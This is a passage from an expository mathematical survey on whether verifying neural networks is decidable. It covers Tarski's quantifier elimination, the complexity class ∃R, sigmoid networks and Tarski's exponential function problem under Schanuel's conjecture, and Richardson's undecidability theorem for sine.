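Programmers implemented Tarski's procedure on computers in the 1950s, but it was too slow to produce interesting results. George Collins later found a much faster method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition. It divides space into finitely many cells on which every polynomial in the formula has a constant sign, then tests one sample point in each cell. To find the cells, the method computes polynomials in one fewer variable that mark where the arrangement of the original polynomials' roots changes, and repeats this until one variable is left. Each step can roughly square the degrees, so with n variables and initial degree d, the degrees can reach d^(2ⁿ). The running time is therefore doubly exponential in the number of variables.

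Quantifier elimination cannot avoid this growth in general, because its output can be that long. Matoušek illustrates this with g(x) = 4x(1 − x). This function is also a very small network, because it equals 1 − (2x − 1)² and so needs only one neuron with a square activation. Each number strictly between 0 and 1 comes from two inputs, so k applications of g map 2ᵏ different inputs to 1/2.

A short formula can describe a huge number of passes. A point x leads to y in 2m passes if x leads to some midpoint z in m passes and z leads to y in another m. A "for all" quantifier lets one copy of the formula for m passes cover both halves, so each doubling adds only a fixed number of symbols. After n doublings, a formula of length proportional to n describes 2ᵏ separate points, where k = 2ⁿ. A quantifier-free formula in one variable that writes powers out as products can describe only about as many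 separate pieces as it has symbols, so it needs length doubly exponential in n to describe the same points.

Verification queries are easier because they are existential sentences, with no alternation between "for all" and "there exists", and they need only a yes or no rather than an equivalent formula. Faster algorithms for such sentences compute a finite set of sample points that includes at least one in every connected piece of the solution set, instead of removing the variables one by one. For m polynomials of degree at most d in n variables, Matoušek gives a bound of mⁿ⁺¹ · (d + 1)ᶜⁿ arithmetic operations for some constant c, which is only singly exponential in n. John Canny showed in 1988 that polynomial memory is enough, which places the problem in the class PSPACE.

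### The class ∃R

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class ∃R contains every problem that translates into this one in polynomial time. A problem is ∃R-hard if every problem in ∃R translates into it in polynomial time, and ∃R-complete if it is also in ∃R. Many problems in geometry and algebra are ∃R-complete.

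Miltzow (2026) proves in *Beyond Bits* that ∃R contains NP, using the NP-complete problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbours differ. Polynomials can express such a problem because an equation like x(x − 1)(x − 2) = 0 restricts a real variable to three values, one for each colour.

Most researchers expect ∃R to be larger than NP, because a solution may be too long to serve as a certificate. For example, a chain of n square neurons that starts with 2 computes 2ᵏ with k = 2ⁿ, which has more than 2ⁿ binary digits. If a ReLU network has a counterexample, it always has a short rational one, but with square activations the only counterexample may be irrational or enormously long.

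The same difficulty occurs in problems that don't mention polynomials. Matoušek considers whether the vertices of a given graph can be drawn as line segments so that two segments cross exactly when an edge joins their vertices. Some graphs with n vertices have such a drawing, but writing the endpoints with whole-number coordinates takes a number of digits exponential in n. Researchers had conjectured that a polynomial number would always be enough. Deciding whether a graph has such a drawing is also ∃R-complete.

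In autumn 2026 the upper bound on ∃R improved for the first time since Canny's result. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) proves that ∃R lies in the counting hierarchy, a part of PSPACE. The hierarchy's first level above P consists of problems that ask whether more than half of all candidate certificates pass a polynomial-time check. At each higher level, the check may also consult an oracle for the level below. ChatGPT wrote essentially all of the proof, which was complete by 29 September. A week later OpenAI published its own proof, which *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists among the results of an unreleased internal model. OpenAI's proof places ∃R at level 26 of the hierarchy, a weaker bound than Meiburg's level 4.

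Both proofs also cover sentences with any fixed number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists", so they apply to properties such as "every number between 0 and 2 is an output". They handle the long solutions by determining individual digits of huge numbers without writing the numbers down. The new bound does not by itself give a faster verifier, because the known algorithms for the counting hierarchy take exponential time.

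### Wurm's classification

Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, sorts activation functions by how hard they make verification. The results also allow networks to contain neurons that apply the identity. A function is "semilinear" if finitely many linear equations and inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", describe its graph. Semilinear functions can have jumps, as the sign function does.

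| Activation function | Complexity of verification | Algorithm that always works |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | in P | linear programming |
| Semilinear, such as ReLU or sign | in NP, and NP-complete for both examples | splitting into linear programs |
| Any non-linear polynomial | ∃R-complete | Tarski's method and its faster successors |
| Exponential, arctan, Gaussian | ∃R-hard | none known |

Coefficients are rational throughout.

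For non-linear polynomials, membership in ∃R follows from translating a query into a formula. To prove hardness, one turns an arbitrary polynomial system into a network. The system is first broken into additions and squares, with new variables for the intermediate results. Every variable becomes an input of the network, and the additions become linear conditions on the inputs. For each equation v = u², the network has one square neuron that receives u and one identity neuron that receives v, and the output condition requires the two results to be equal. This takes only one hidden layer, so these networks are hard to verify even when they are shallow.

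Functions that are not polynomials can be ∃R-hard because they, too, can express multiplication. The exponential turns sums into products, since eᵘ · eᵛ = eᵘ⁺ᵛ. For arctan, a short calculation shows the connection. The equation

arctan x + arctan y = 2 arctan 1

holds exactly when x is positive and y = 1/x, so arctan neurons can express reciprocals. Reciprocals then give squares, because 1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x) for positive x.

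These hardness results are lower bounds, so they leave open whether a decision algorithm exists. For the exponential, this is Tarski's open question. Wurm also proves that verification is NP-hard for every non-linear function that is continuous on some interval, which covers sigmoid and tanh. The proof combines two neurons much as T does. If necessary, one first rescales f so that f(1/2) is not the average of f(0) and f(1). Then

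f(x) + f(1 − x) − f(0) − f(1)

is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 but not at x = 1/2. Requiring this expression to be 0 therefore permits both end points and excludes an interval around the middle, and this gap is what allows a network to encode NP-hard choices.

The shape of an activation function matters less than whether polynomials can describe it. The function x/√(1 + x²) is S-shaped like tanh, rising from −1 to 1. Yet y equals x/√(1 + x²) exactly when

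y²(1 + x²) = x² and xy ≥ 0,

so Tarski's theorem covers networks that use it. The same is true of the squared ReLU, max(0, x)², which consists of two polynomial pieces. No such description exists for tanh.

The conditions on inputs and outputs can also require a more general decision method. In the 2024 paper on robustness, Wurm shows that several robustness problems for piecewise-linear networks are in coNP if closeness is defined by boxes or other regions with flat sides. The proof's reduction to linear programs fails for Euclidean distance, which gives quadratic conditions, but the problem remains decidable because Tarski's theorem covers these conditions.

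### Why the whole numbers do no harm

Whole-number arithmetic is undecidable. No algorithm can decide in general whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Poonen discusses this question, known as Hilbert's tenth problem. The result does not conflict with Tarski's theorem, even though every whole number is also a real number.

The conflict disappears because the language of real polynomials cannot express "x is a whole number". By quantifier elimination, every set of real numbers definable in the language has a definition without quantifiers, which uses finitely many polynomials in one variable. Their roots divide the real line into finitely many points and intervals, and the formula is either true throughout each one or false throughout it. So every definable set is a finite union of points and intervals. The whole numbers are infinitely many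 isolated points, so they do not form a definable set.

Any single whole number is definable, since 3, for example, is 1 + 1 + 1. Any finite set of whole numbers is definable too. The equation x(x − 1)(x − 2) = 0, for instance, defines the set of 0, 1 and 2. But no formula defines the set of all whole numbers. If one did, we could insert it into any statement about whole numbers and use Tarski's algorithm to decide the result, including every instance of Hilbert's tenth problem, which is known to be undecidable.

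Logicians call a language over the reals o-minimal, short for "order-minimal", if every set of numbers it can define is a finite union of points and intervals. For a network with one input and polynomial activations, this means that the inputs with a bad output form finitely many points and intervals, though their number can be very large, as the repeated passes through 4x(1 − x) show.

O-minimality alone does not guarantee a decision algorithm. Suppose c is a number between 0 and 1 whose n-th binary digit is 1 if the n-th computer program halts and 0 if it doesn't. If we add c to the language as a constant, every definable set of real numbers is still a finite union of points and intervals, because c only changes the coefficients of the polynomials. But a decision algorithm for this language could compare c with rational numbers, which would reveal its digits and solve the halting problem,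 so no such algorithm exists. Tarski's method needs a finite sign table and a way to compute the signs in it, which exact arithmetic provides when the coefficients are rational.

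## Sigmoid and tanh: an open question of Tarski's

Sigmoid and tanh contain the exponential function eˣ, which no formula about real polynomials can define. In the book that set out his decision method, Tarski asked whether his result extends to a language with a symbol for eˣ, meaning that an algorithm could decide every sentence built from real variables, addition, multiplication, comparisons, quantifiers and the exponential. Logicians call this Tarski's exponential function problem, and it has been open since the 1950s.

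A positive answer would mean that verification of sigmoid and tanh networks is decidable. The activation line of a sigmoid neuron, a · (1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ, can be written in the larger language, and so can the line for tanh, a · (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) = eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) used this translation to connect sigmoid networks of any depth with Tarski's problem. A negative answer would not necessarily mean that verification is undecidable, because networks might need only a decidable part of the language. Whether they do depends on what sigmoid neurons can express.

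### Wilkie's theorem

Tarski's method does not extend to the exponential, because quantifier elimination fails. *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) recounts a counterexample of Osgood's, which shows that some formulas with the exponential have no equivalent without quantifiers. In 1996 Alex Wilkie proved a weaker result, that every formula in the language is equivalent to an existential one, whose only quantifiers are "there exist" at the front. This property is called model completeness.

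An existential formula defines a projection of the solution set of an equation between polynomials in x₁, …, xₙ and their exponentials, meaning that only some of the coordinates are kept. Khovanskii had shown that such a solution set has finitely many connected pieces. The projection of a connected piece is connected, so every definable set of real numbers is a finite union of points and intervals. The real numbers with the exponential are therefore o-minimal, as they are with polynomials alone.

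So no formula with the exponential defines the whole numbers, and nobody can prove undecidability by encoding Hilbert's tenth problem directly. But o-minimality does not guarantee that a decision algorithm exists, as we saw in the example of the constant whose digits encode the halting problem.

Verification queries are existential sentences, which take much less computation to decide than sentences that mix quantifiers when only polynomials are involved. Once the exponential is included, an algorithm that decides existential sentences would be enough to decide every sentence in the language. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie found a set of axioms that a program can list and that, together with all true existential sentences, prove every true sentence. If an algorithm could decide the existential sentences, a program could add the true ones to the axioms and list proofs until it found a proof of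 a given sentence or of its negation. One of the two is true, so the search would always end.

### The equivalence theorem

Isac and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. NLReLU is ln(1 + ReLU(x)).

One direction is the translation above, with a further line for NLReLU: eᵃ = 1 + ReLU(z). The other direction must express exponentials and products with nothing but these activation functions and linear arithmetic. It starts with the logarithm. An existential formula can use a neuron backwards, by naming a number u and requiring σ(u) = x. For x between 0 and 1, choose u, v and w such that

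- σ(u) = x, which gives u = ln x − ln(1 − x),
- tanh(v) = x, which gives 2v = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x),
- w = NLReLU(x), which gives w = ln(1 + x).

Then u − 2v + w = ln x, because the other logarithms cancel. For x ≥ 1, ln x is NLReLU(x − 1).

The logarithm gives the exponential, since y = eˣ means that x = ln y. It also gives products, since for positive numbers c = a · b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. Negative factors and zero need only a few separate cases. (The same product rule makes verification undecidable for some networks that combine NLReLU with sine.)

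Any existential sentence with exponentials thus becomes a verification query. Isac and colleagues know of no general method for rewriting a formula with eˣ in existential form, so to cover the whole language they use the function e^(1/(1 + x²)) instead. Macintyre and Wilkie provide such a method for this function and show that a decision algorithm for its language would yield one for the full exponential.

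The theorem applies to the set of activation functions as a whole. Tanh adds nothing to sigmoid, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, but the proof needs NLReLU, which is rare in practice, for the term ln(1 + x) and for all logarithms of numbers above 1. Isac and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and leave removing it to future work. Bollig states the equivalence for the same set.

### Sigmoid alone

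Hankala and colleagues prove an equivalence with the exponential for training, where the weights are unknown, with sigmoid as the only activation function. The equivalence also holds for verification, by an argument that replaces NLReLU with products of bounded quantities. This argument is not in Isac and colleagues' paper.

1. **Reciprocals.** Take a number a between 0 and 1, and choose p and r with σ(p) = a and σ(r) = 2/3. Then r = ln 2, so adding r to p doubles eᵖ. This makes c = σ(p + r) equal to 2a/(1 + a), and therefore 1/(1 + a) = 1 − c/2. So sigmoid neurons can express the reciprocal of any number between 1 and 2. Rescaling extends this to any fixed interval of positive numbers that stays away from 0.
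2. **Products.** As with arctan, reciprocals give squares, and squares give products. This works for factors in any fixed range, such as −10 to 10.
3. **Exponentials.** If s = σ(x), then eˣ · (1 − s) = s. For x between 0 and 1 this is a product of bounded quantities, so step 2 covers it.
4. **Unbounded numbers.** Every real number is a quotient p/q with p between −1 and 1 and q above 0 and at most 1. If one represents each variable by such a pair and clears the denominators, every polynomial equation or inequality involves only products of bounded quantities. The function exp(1/(1 + x²)) fits too, because its exponents lie between 0 and 1.

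Sigmoid neurons with linear conditions can therefore express every existential sentence about polynomials and exp(1/(1 + x²)). By Macintyre and Wilkie's results, if an algorithm could verify sigmoid networks, the answer to Tarski's question would be yes. The same holds for tanh, since σ(x) = (1 + tanh(x/2))/2. The argument needs conditions that relate inputs to outputs, which Isac and colleagues' definition of a query permits. If input and output conditions must be separate, the argument still works if the network has neurons that copy the inputs to the output.

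All the quantities in these steps can stay within a fixed range, so confining the inputs to a box does not by itself make the problem decidable. The steps also strengthen the hardness result for sigmoid from NP-hardness, which follows from Wurm's general theorem, to ∃R-hardness. Wurm's ∃R-hardness result covers the exponential, arctan and the Gaussian, and Bournez and colleagues restate it for every activation function that can define the exponential on some interval. Steps 1 to 3 show that sigmoid and tanh can do this.

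### One hidden layer

Ivanov and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer when each input ranges over an interval and the output condition does not involve the inputs. The result does not depend on Tarski's problem. The proof replaces the inputs x and y with the variables z = e⁻ˣ and w = e⁻ʸ. Sums in an exponent then become products of powers, so that e^(−2x−3y), for example, becomes z²w³. Every neuron becomes a quotient of polynomials, and Tarski's method decides the resulting formula.

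The theorem assumes that eᵇ is rational for every hidden bias b, and it places a similar condition on the ends of the input intervals. Ivanov and colleagues call this assumption mild because very small changes to the parameters can satisfy it. But by the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem of 1885, the exponential of any rational number other than 0 is irrational. If the biases and interval ends are rational, as they normally are in verification queries, the assumption holds only when all hidden biases are 0 and the only permitted input is 0.

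A small change to the proof removes this restriction. The irrational constants stay in the formula. If D is a common denominator of the weights, biases and interval endpoints, these constants are all powers of c = e^(1/D). Tarski's method can treat c as an unknown and eliminate the other variables, which leaves finitely many polynomial conditions on c.

By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, c is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. Each remaining polynomial is therefore either the zero polynomial or nonzero at c, and in the second case we can find its sign by computing c to enough digits. So verification of these one-layer networks is decidable without assuming any unproved conjecture.

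The network T has one hidden layer. With z = e^(2x−1), its output becomes

z/(1 + z) + 1/(1 + z),

which simplifies to 1, so the output can never exceed 1.

The substitution no longer works if a condition relates an input to an output, because the formula then contains both x and eˣ. The argument for sigmoid alone relies on such conditions. A second hidden layer causes a different problem, since sigmoids then appear inside the exponents.

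### Why more digits do not help

A purely numerical method cannot reach the same answer for T. At x = 1/4, the two neurons output σ(−0.5) = 0.37754… and σ(0.5) = 0.62245…. A program that computes a limited number of decimal places can only show that their sum lies within some interval.

| Decimal places | σ(−0.5) lies between | σ(0.5) lies between | The sum lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.377 and 0.378 | 0.622 and 0.623 | 0.999 and 1.001 |
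| 6 | 0.377540 and 0.377541 | 0.622459 and 0.622460 | 0.999999 and 1.000001 |

The enclosure shrinks but always contains numbers above 1, so a program that waits for the upper bound to drop to 1 never stops. This happens at every rational input except x = 1/2, because both outputs are irrational and no finite decimal equals them. Isac and colleagues' second theorem concerns queries with a small error tolerance, which avoid this difficulty.

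The same difficulty arises whenever an algorithm has to find the sign of an expression with exponentials or logarithms. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture* that the algorithm must also search for a proof of equality while it approximates the value, in case the value is exactly 0.

One such search looks for relations between the exponents. For the expression σ(1/2) + σ(−1/2) − 1, the exponents 1/2 and −1/2 add up to 0. If B stands for e^(1/2), then e^(−1/2) is 1/B, and the expression becomes

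B/(1 + B) + 1/(1 + B) − 1.

This is 0 for every positive B, so ordinary algebra proves the equality without computing any digits of B. If the expression had not simplified to 0 after all relations between the exponents had been applied, one would expect its value to be nonzero. For expressions with nested exponentials, nobody can prove this in general, but it follows from a conjecture that Stephen Schanuel proposed in the 1960s.

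### Schanuel's conjecture

The conjecture uses two notions of independence. Numbers are linearly independent over the rationals if no sum of rational multiples of them is 0, unless all the multiples are 0. They are algebraically independent if no polynomial with rational coefficients is 0 at them, except the zero polynomial. Schanuel's conjecture is the following statement:

*If β₁, …, βₖ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least k of the 2k numbers β₁, …, βₖ, exp(β₁), …, exp(βₖ) are algebraically independent.*

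Schanuel's conjecture is, roughly, that the only polynomial relations between numbers and their exponentials are those that follow from the rule eᵘ⁺ᵛ = eᵘ · eᵛ and from relations already present. The conjecture covers complex numbers, but the version for real numbers is enough for Tarski's problem.

The numbers ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5 are linearly independent over the rationals, because a linear relation between them would give two different prime factorisations of the same number. Their exponentials are 2, 3 and 5, which are rational and so cannot belong to an algebraically independent set. The conjecture therefore implies that the three logarithms are algebraically independent. Baker's theorem of 1966 excludes linear relations between them, but the conjecture would also exclude nonlinear ones, such as a relation between ln 2 · ln 3 and (ln 5)². Even the algebraic independence of e and π, which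 follows from the complex version of the conjecture, is unproved.

A two-layer network with one sigmoid neuron per layer shows how the conjecture helps verification. On input 1, its output is σ(σ(1)), or about 0.675. If this number were rational, comparing it with that rational number by computing digits would never end. Since σ(1) is irrational, 1 and σ(1) are linearly independent, so the conjecture implies that two of the numbers 1, σ(1), e and exp(σ(1)) are algebraically independent. The number 1 cannot be in such a pair, and σ(1) = e/(1 + e) is algebraically dependent on e, so the pair must include exp(σ(1)). Therefore exp(σ(1)) is transcendental, and so is σ(σ(1)). Comparing σ(σ(1)) with any rational number then takes only finitely many digits.

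According to Karimov and colleagues, leading number theorists of the 1970s thought the conjecture very likely true but extremely hard to prove, and little has changed since. D'Aquino and Eterović still had to assume it in *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) to prove a theorem about the common zeros of exponential polynomials, which are sums of exponentials with polynomial coefficients. Tarski's question is also still open.

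### The Macintyre–Wilkie procedure

In 1996 Macintyre and Wilkie proved that Tarski's question has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers. Their procedure alternates between two tasks. It lists proofs from a fixed initial set of axioms, looking for a proof of the given sentence or its negation. It also searches for certificates that prove existential sentences, and adds each sentence it certifies to the axioms.

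To certify an existential sentence, the procedure works as follows:

1. Turn the sentence into a single equation. Since eᵗ takes every positive value and no other, an inequality F < 0 becomes F + eᵗ = 0 with a new variable t. Several equations F = 0 and G = 0 become F² + G² = 0. The question is now whether some polynomial P in n variables and their exponentials has a real zero.
2. Guess where a zero might be. A guess consists of a rational point, an error bound, and n auxiliary equations of the same kind in the n variables.
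3. Check that the auxiliary equations have exactly one common solution γ within the error bound of the point. A standard test for Newton's method, which improves approximate solutions step by step, can prove this.
4. Check that P is exactly 0 at γ. If so, the sentence is true. If not, try the next guess.

For instance, the point (ln 2, ln 3, ln 5) has irrational coordinates, but the equations eˣ = 2, eʸ = 3 and eᶻ = 5 determine it exactly. Wilkie had shown that whenever P has a zero, some system of auxiliary equations isolates one of its zeros in this way. A program can work through the infinite list of guesses one by one, so it eventually reaches a correct one.

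Step 4 is the difficult one because it must distinguish an exact zero from a very small value. Khovanskii's work shows that the auxiliary equations have only finitely many solutions that Newton's method can isolate. P therefore takes only finitely many values at these solutions, so there is a whole number η such that every non-zero value is larger than 1/η in size. If the program had η, it could compute P(γ) to within 1/(2η). A result of at most 1/(2η) in size would prove that P(γ) is 0, and a larger one would prove that it is not.

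Such an η always exists, but no known algorithm provably computes it from P and the auxiliary equations. The weak Schanuel conjecture is that such an algorithm exists. It follows from the real version of Schanuel's conjecture, and Macintyre and Wilkie proved that it is equivalent to a positive answer to Tarski's question. So a counterexample to Schanuel's conjecture would not show that the language is undecidable.

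The procedure can also run without a known η, accepting only equalities it can prove. Schanuel's conjecture implies that every true equality has a proof of the required kind. If the conjecture is false, the procedure may run forever on some sentences, but it never gives a wrong answer, so a "safe" verdict on a sigmoid network would be reliable either way.

### Axioms for the exponential

Berarducci and Gallinaro give a simpler description of the same language, again under Schanuel's conjecture for real numbers. Macintyre and Wilkie needed the true existential sentences as additional axioms. Berarducci and Gallinaro show that three familiar kinds of axioms are enough:

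- the usual rules for adding, multiplying and comparing numbers,
- the equations exp(0) = 1 and exp′ = exp, where exp′ is the derivative,
- the principle that every non-empty definable set with an upper bound has a least upper bound.

If the conjecture holds, these axioms prove or refute every sentence in the language. A program can then decide a sentence by listing proofs from the axioms until one proves or refutes it. The program needs no separate search for zeros, but this method gives no limit on how long it may run.

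So if Schanuel's conjecture is true, every safe sigmoid network can be proved safe from these axioms. The proof for T is short. The equations for exp imply that exp(x + y) = exp(x) · exp(y), and therefore that σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1.

Without assuming the conjecture, Berarducci and Gallinaro prove model completeness for similar axioms about an exponential function that equals eˣ between −1 and 1 and is 0 elsewhere. But they need the conjecture to show that these axioms, too, settle every sentence.

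### What is decidable without the conjecture

Some problems need only a small part of the exponential function, and an algorithm for these may exist whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true. In *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (STACS 2025), Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti collect several such results and add a new one. They study existential sentences about real polynomials that may also require a variable to be an integer power of a fixed number. If that number is e, for example, the allowed values are …, 1/e, 1, e, e², ….

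| Addition to real polynomials | Is there a decision algorithm? |
|---|---|
| One use of y = eˣ, in sentences of the form "there are x and y such that …" | Yes, and the program Redlog implements it |
| The set of integer powers of 2 | Yes, even with mixed quantifiers |
| The set of integer powers of e or of π, in existential sentences | Yes, in triply exponential time |
| The sets of integer powers of 2 and of 3 together | No |
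| The function eˣ for all real x | Open, and yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds |

The algorithm in the top row covers some networks that the substitution for one hidden layer cannot handle. If a network has one input and one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons without biases, all its exponentials are powers of a single one, e^(x/D), where D is a common denominator of the weights. One use of the exponential is then enough, even if the query relates the input to the output.

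Powers of e are easier to handle than the full exponential because number theory provides the missing bound. If p is a polynomial with integer coefficients, then p(e) is either 0 or at least a certain distance from 0, which can be computed from the degree of p and the size of its coefficients. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti call such a bound a root barrier. It serves the same purpose as η in the Macintyre–Wilkie procedure, but it concerns a single known number, whereas η must cover solutions of arbitrary equations with exponentials.

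A language can be decidable without being o-minimal. For example, the language that includes the powers of 2 is decidable, even though they are infinitely many isolated points, like the whole numbers. Adding the powers of 3 as well makes the language undecidable, by a theorem of Hieronymi.

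## Richardson's theorem: how sine and multiplication bring in the whole numbers

Adding sine to the language of real polynomials makes it undecidable, even for existential sentences. Sine has infinitely many evenly spaced zeros, so the larger language is not o-minimal. The larger language can define the set of all whole numbers, which neither polynomials nor the real exponential can do. Ratschan notes in *Deciding Predicate Logical Theories of Real-Valued Functions* (2026) that sine can encode the integers because it is periodic.

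Daniel Richardson proved the first theorem of this kind in 1968. The argument is shorter today because it can start from the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which was completed in 1970.

### The argument in three steps

The sentences in question may use real variables, addition, multiplication, comparisons and sine. "Whole numbers" include the negative ones.

1. **Define π.** Require sin p = 0 and 3 ≤ p ≤ 4. The zeros of sine are the whole-number multiples of π, and only π itself lies between 3 and 4, so p = π.
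2. **Define the whole numbers.** Require sin(p · x) = 0. This holds exactly when πx is a whole-number multiple of π, which means that x is a whole number.
3. **Add a polynomial equation.** For a polynomial P with whole-number coefficients, form the sentence "there exist real numbers p, x₁, …, xₙ such that 3 ≤ p ≤ 4, sin p = 0, sin(p · x₁) = 0, …, sin(p · xₙ) = 0 and P(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0".

The sentence is true exactly when P = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. A decision algorithm for such sentences would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, and no algorithm can do that.

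The sine conditions can make an easy equation very hard to solve. For example, x² − 61y² = 1 with y ≥ 1 has the real solution x = √62, y = 1, but its smallest whole-number solution is x = 1,766,319,049, y = 226,153,980. For equations in general, there is no computable limit beyond which an algorithm can stop searching for whole-number solutions.

### Hilbert's tenth problem

In 1900 David Hilbert published a list of 23 mathematical problems. The tenth, which *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (2026) quotes in full, was to find a process that determines in finitely many operations whether a given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such process exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

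Their theorem connects two kinds of sets of whole numbers. A set is listable if some program, left running forever, prints exactly its members. A set is Diophantine if there is a polynomial P with whole-number coefficients such that a whole number a belongs to the set exactly when P(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has a whole-number solution. The square numbers are Diophantine, with the equation a − x² = 0. So are the non-negative whole numbers, because a ≥ 0 exactly when a = x² + y² + z² + z for some whole numbers x, y and z.

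Every Diophantine set is listable, since a program can try all combinations of whole numbers one after another. The Davis–Putnam–Robinson–Matiyasevich theorem is the converse, that every listable set is Diophantine.

Polynomial equations can therefore encode any computation. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. By the theorem, some polynomial equation has a whole-number solution exactly when this program stops.

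Poonen numbers the programs and considers the set of numbers whose programs halt. This set is listable because an algorithm can, in round N, run the first N programs for N steps each and print the numbers of those that have halted. By the theorem, there is a single polynomial P such that, for every program number a, P(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has a whole-number solution exactly when program a halts. An algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem would therefore solve the halting problem.

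In 1961 Davis, Putnam and Robinson proved the analogous theorem for equations that may also contain powers with variable exponents, such as 2ˣ. Matiyasevich completed the proof by showing that polynomial equations can express exponentiation. Some simple polynomial equations already have solutions that grow exponentially. For instance, the non-negative integers y for which 3y² + 1 is a square are 0, 1, 4, 15, 56 and so on, where each number from 4 onward is four times the previous one minus the one before that.

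### How many unknowns are enough

With a single unknown, the problem is decidable. The absolute value of any whole-number solution is at most the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so there are only finitely many candidates to test.

Zhi-Wei Sun announced in 1992 that eleven unknowns are enough for undecidability. *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of this and also bounds the degree. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation with at most eleven unknowns and degree below 2 · 10⁶³, whether the equation has an integer solution. *Ten unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers* (Sun, 2026) lowers the number of unknowns to ten. Matiyasevich proved that nine are enough if the unknowns may only take the values 0, 1, 2 and so on.

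For sentences with sine, ten unknowns mean eleven real variables, with the eleventh standing for π.

Whether an algorithm can decide if polynomial equations have solutions depends on which numbers the variables range over. If they range over all real numbers, Tarski's method decides whether any polynomial equation has a solution. For the rational numbers, the question was open when Poonen wrote his survey, but OpenAI has since proved that no algorithm exists there either. Later work also defined the whole numbers within the rationals by a polynomial equation, and *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (Sun, 2026) builds on it to reduce the number of auxiliary unknowns in such a definition from 221 to 26. So in a language with multiplication, an activation function would lead to undecidability even if it only made the rational numbers definable by an existential formula.

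### What Richardson proved in 1968

Richardson worked before Matiyasevich's theorem and had to start from equations with exponentials. This explains the class of functions in the original result. As Laczkovich (2025) describes it in *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions*, it is the smallest class that

- contains the constants 1, ln 2 and π and the functions x, sin x and eˣ,
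- also contains the sum, difference, product and composition of any two of its members.

Sine and π single out the whole numbers, because sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is a whole number. The theorem includes the exponential function and ln 2 to express powers of 2, since 2ˣ = e^(x · ln 2).

No algorithm can decide whether a given function in this class ever takes a negative value. In verification terms, this is the question of whether some real input produces an output below 0.

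Richardson also showed that if the absolute value is added to the allowed functions, no algorithm can decide whether an expression is identically zero, meaning that it equals 0 for every input. The expression |f| − f is identically zero exactly when f is never negative, so an algorithm for this problem would also decide whether f is ever negative, which is undecidable.

For networks, the corresponding question is whether two of them compute the same function. ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Other functions with corners can take its place, such as arcsin(sin x), whose graph is a zigzag of straight pieces. Laczkovich remarks in *Elementary functions* that the conclusion about zero holds for elementary functions if arcsin counts as one of them.

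The result also limits computer algebra. A canonical form is a standard way of writing expressions that gives equal functions the same expression. A program that could compute canonical forms could test whether two functions are equal by comparing their forms. B. F. Caviness concluded in *On Canonical Forms and Simplification* (1970) that sufficiently rich classes of expressions have no canonical forms, but that a large subclass does if a certain conjecture in number theory is true.

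### From equations to strict inequalities

The three-step sentence demands exact equalities, such as sin(p · x) = 0. One might hope that the problem becomes decidable if a small error is allowed. To see why it does not, consider the obvious way to combine all the equations into one function:

P² + sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ).

This is 0 exactly at the whole-number solutions of P = 0 and positive everywhere else. But it can come arbitrarily close to 0 even when there is no such solution.

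For example, no whole numbers x and y with y ≥ 1 satisfy x² = 2y², because √2 is irrational. But if y is a whole number and x = y√2, the equation holds exactly, and x can be very close to a whole number.

| y | x = y√2 | sin²(πx) | 4x² · sin²(πx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8284… | 0.263 | 8.43 |
| 12 | 16.9705… | 0.00853 | 9.82 |
| 70 | 98.9949… | 0.000252 | 9.87 |
| 408 | 576.9991… | 0.0000074 | 9.87 |

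With an error tolerance of 0.001, the point in the row for y = 70 would count as a solution, although none exists.

The last column shows the remedy, which is to multiply sin²(πx) by 4x², the square of the polynomial's approximate slope in the x direction. The polynomial x² − 2y² is 0 at x = y√2. At the whole number nearest to that x, its value is a whole number other than 0, so its size is at least 1. Since the slope is about 2x, the two points are at least about 1/(2x) apart. This distance shrinks as x grows, but the factor 4x² cancels the shrinking.

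Poonen's version of Richardson's theorem applies this idea to every polynomial P with the function

L = −2 + 4P² + G · (sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ)),

where G is a positive polynomial that grows fast enough. One suitable choice is G = 100M², where M is a polynomial that is at least 1 and bounds the slope of P everywhere within half a unit of x in each coordinate. To construct M, take the derivatives of P with respect to each variable, make all their coefficients positive, replace each xᵢ by xᵢ² + 1, and add up the results and 1.

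Now suppose that L is at most 1 at some point x. Then there is a true solution nearby:

1. Both terms after the −2 are non-negative, so neither exceeds 3. From 4P² ≤ 3 it follows that P(x) is less than 0.87 in size. The sum of the squared sines is at most 3/G.
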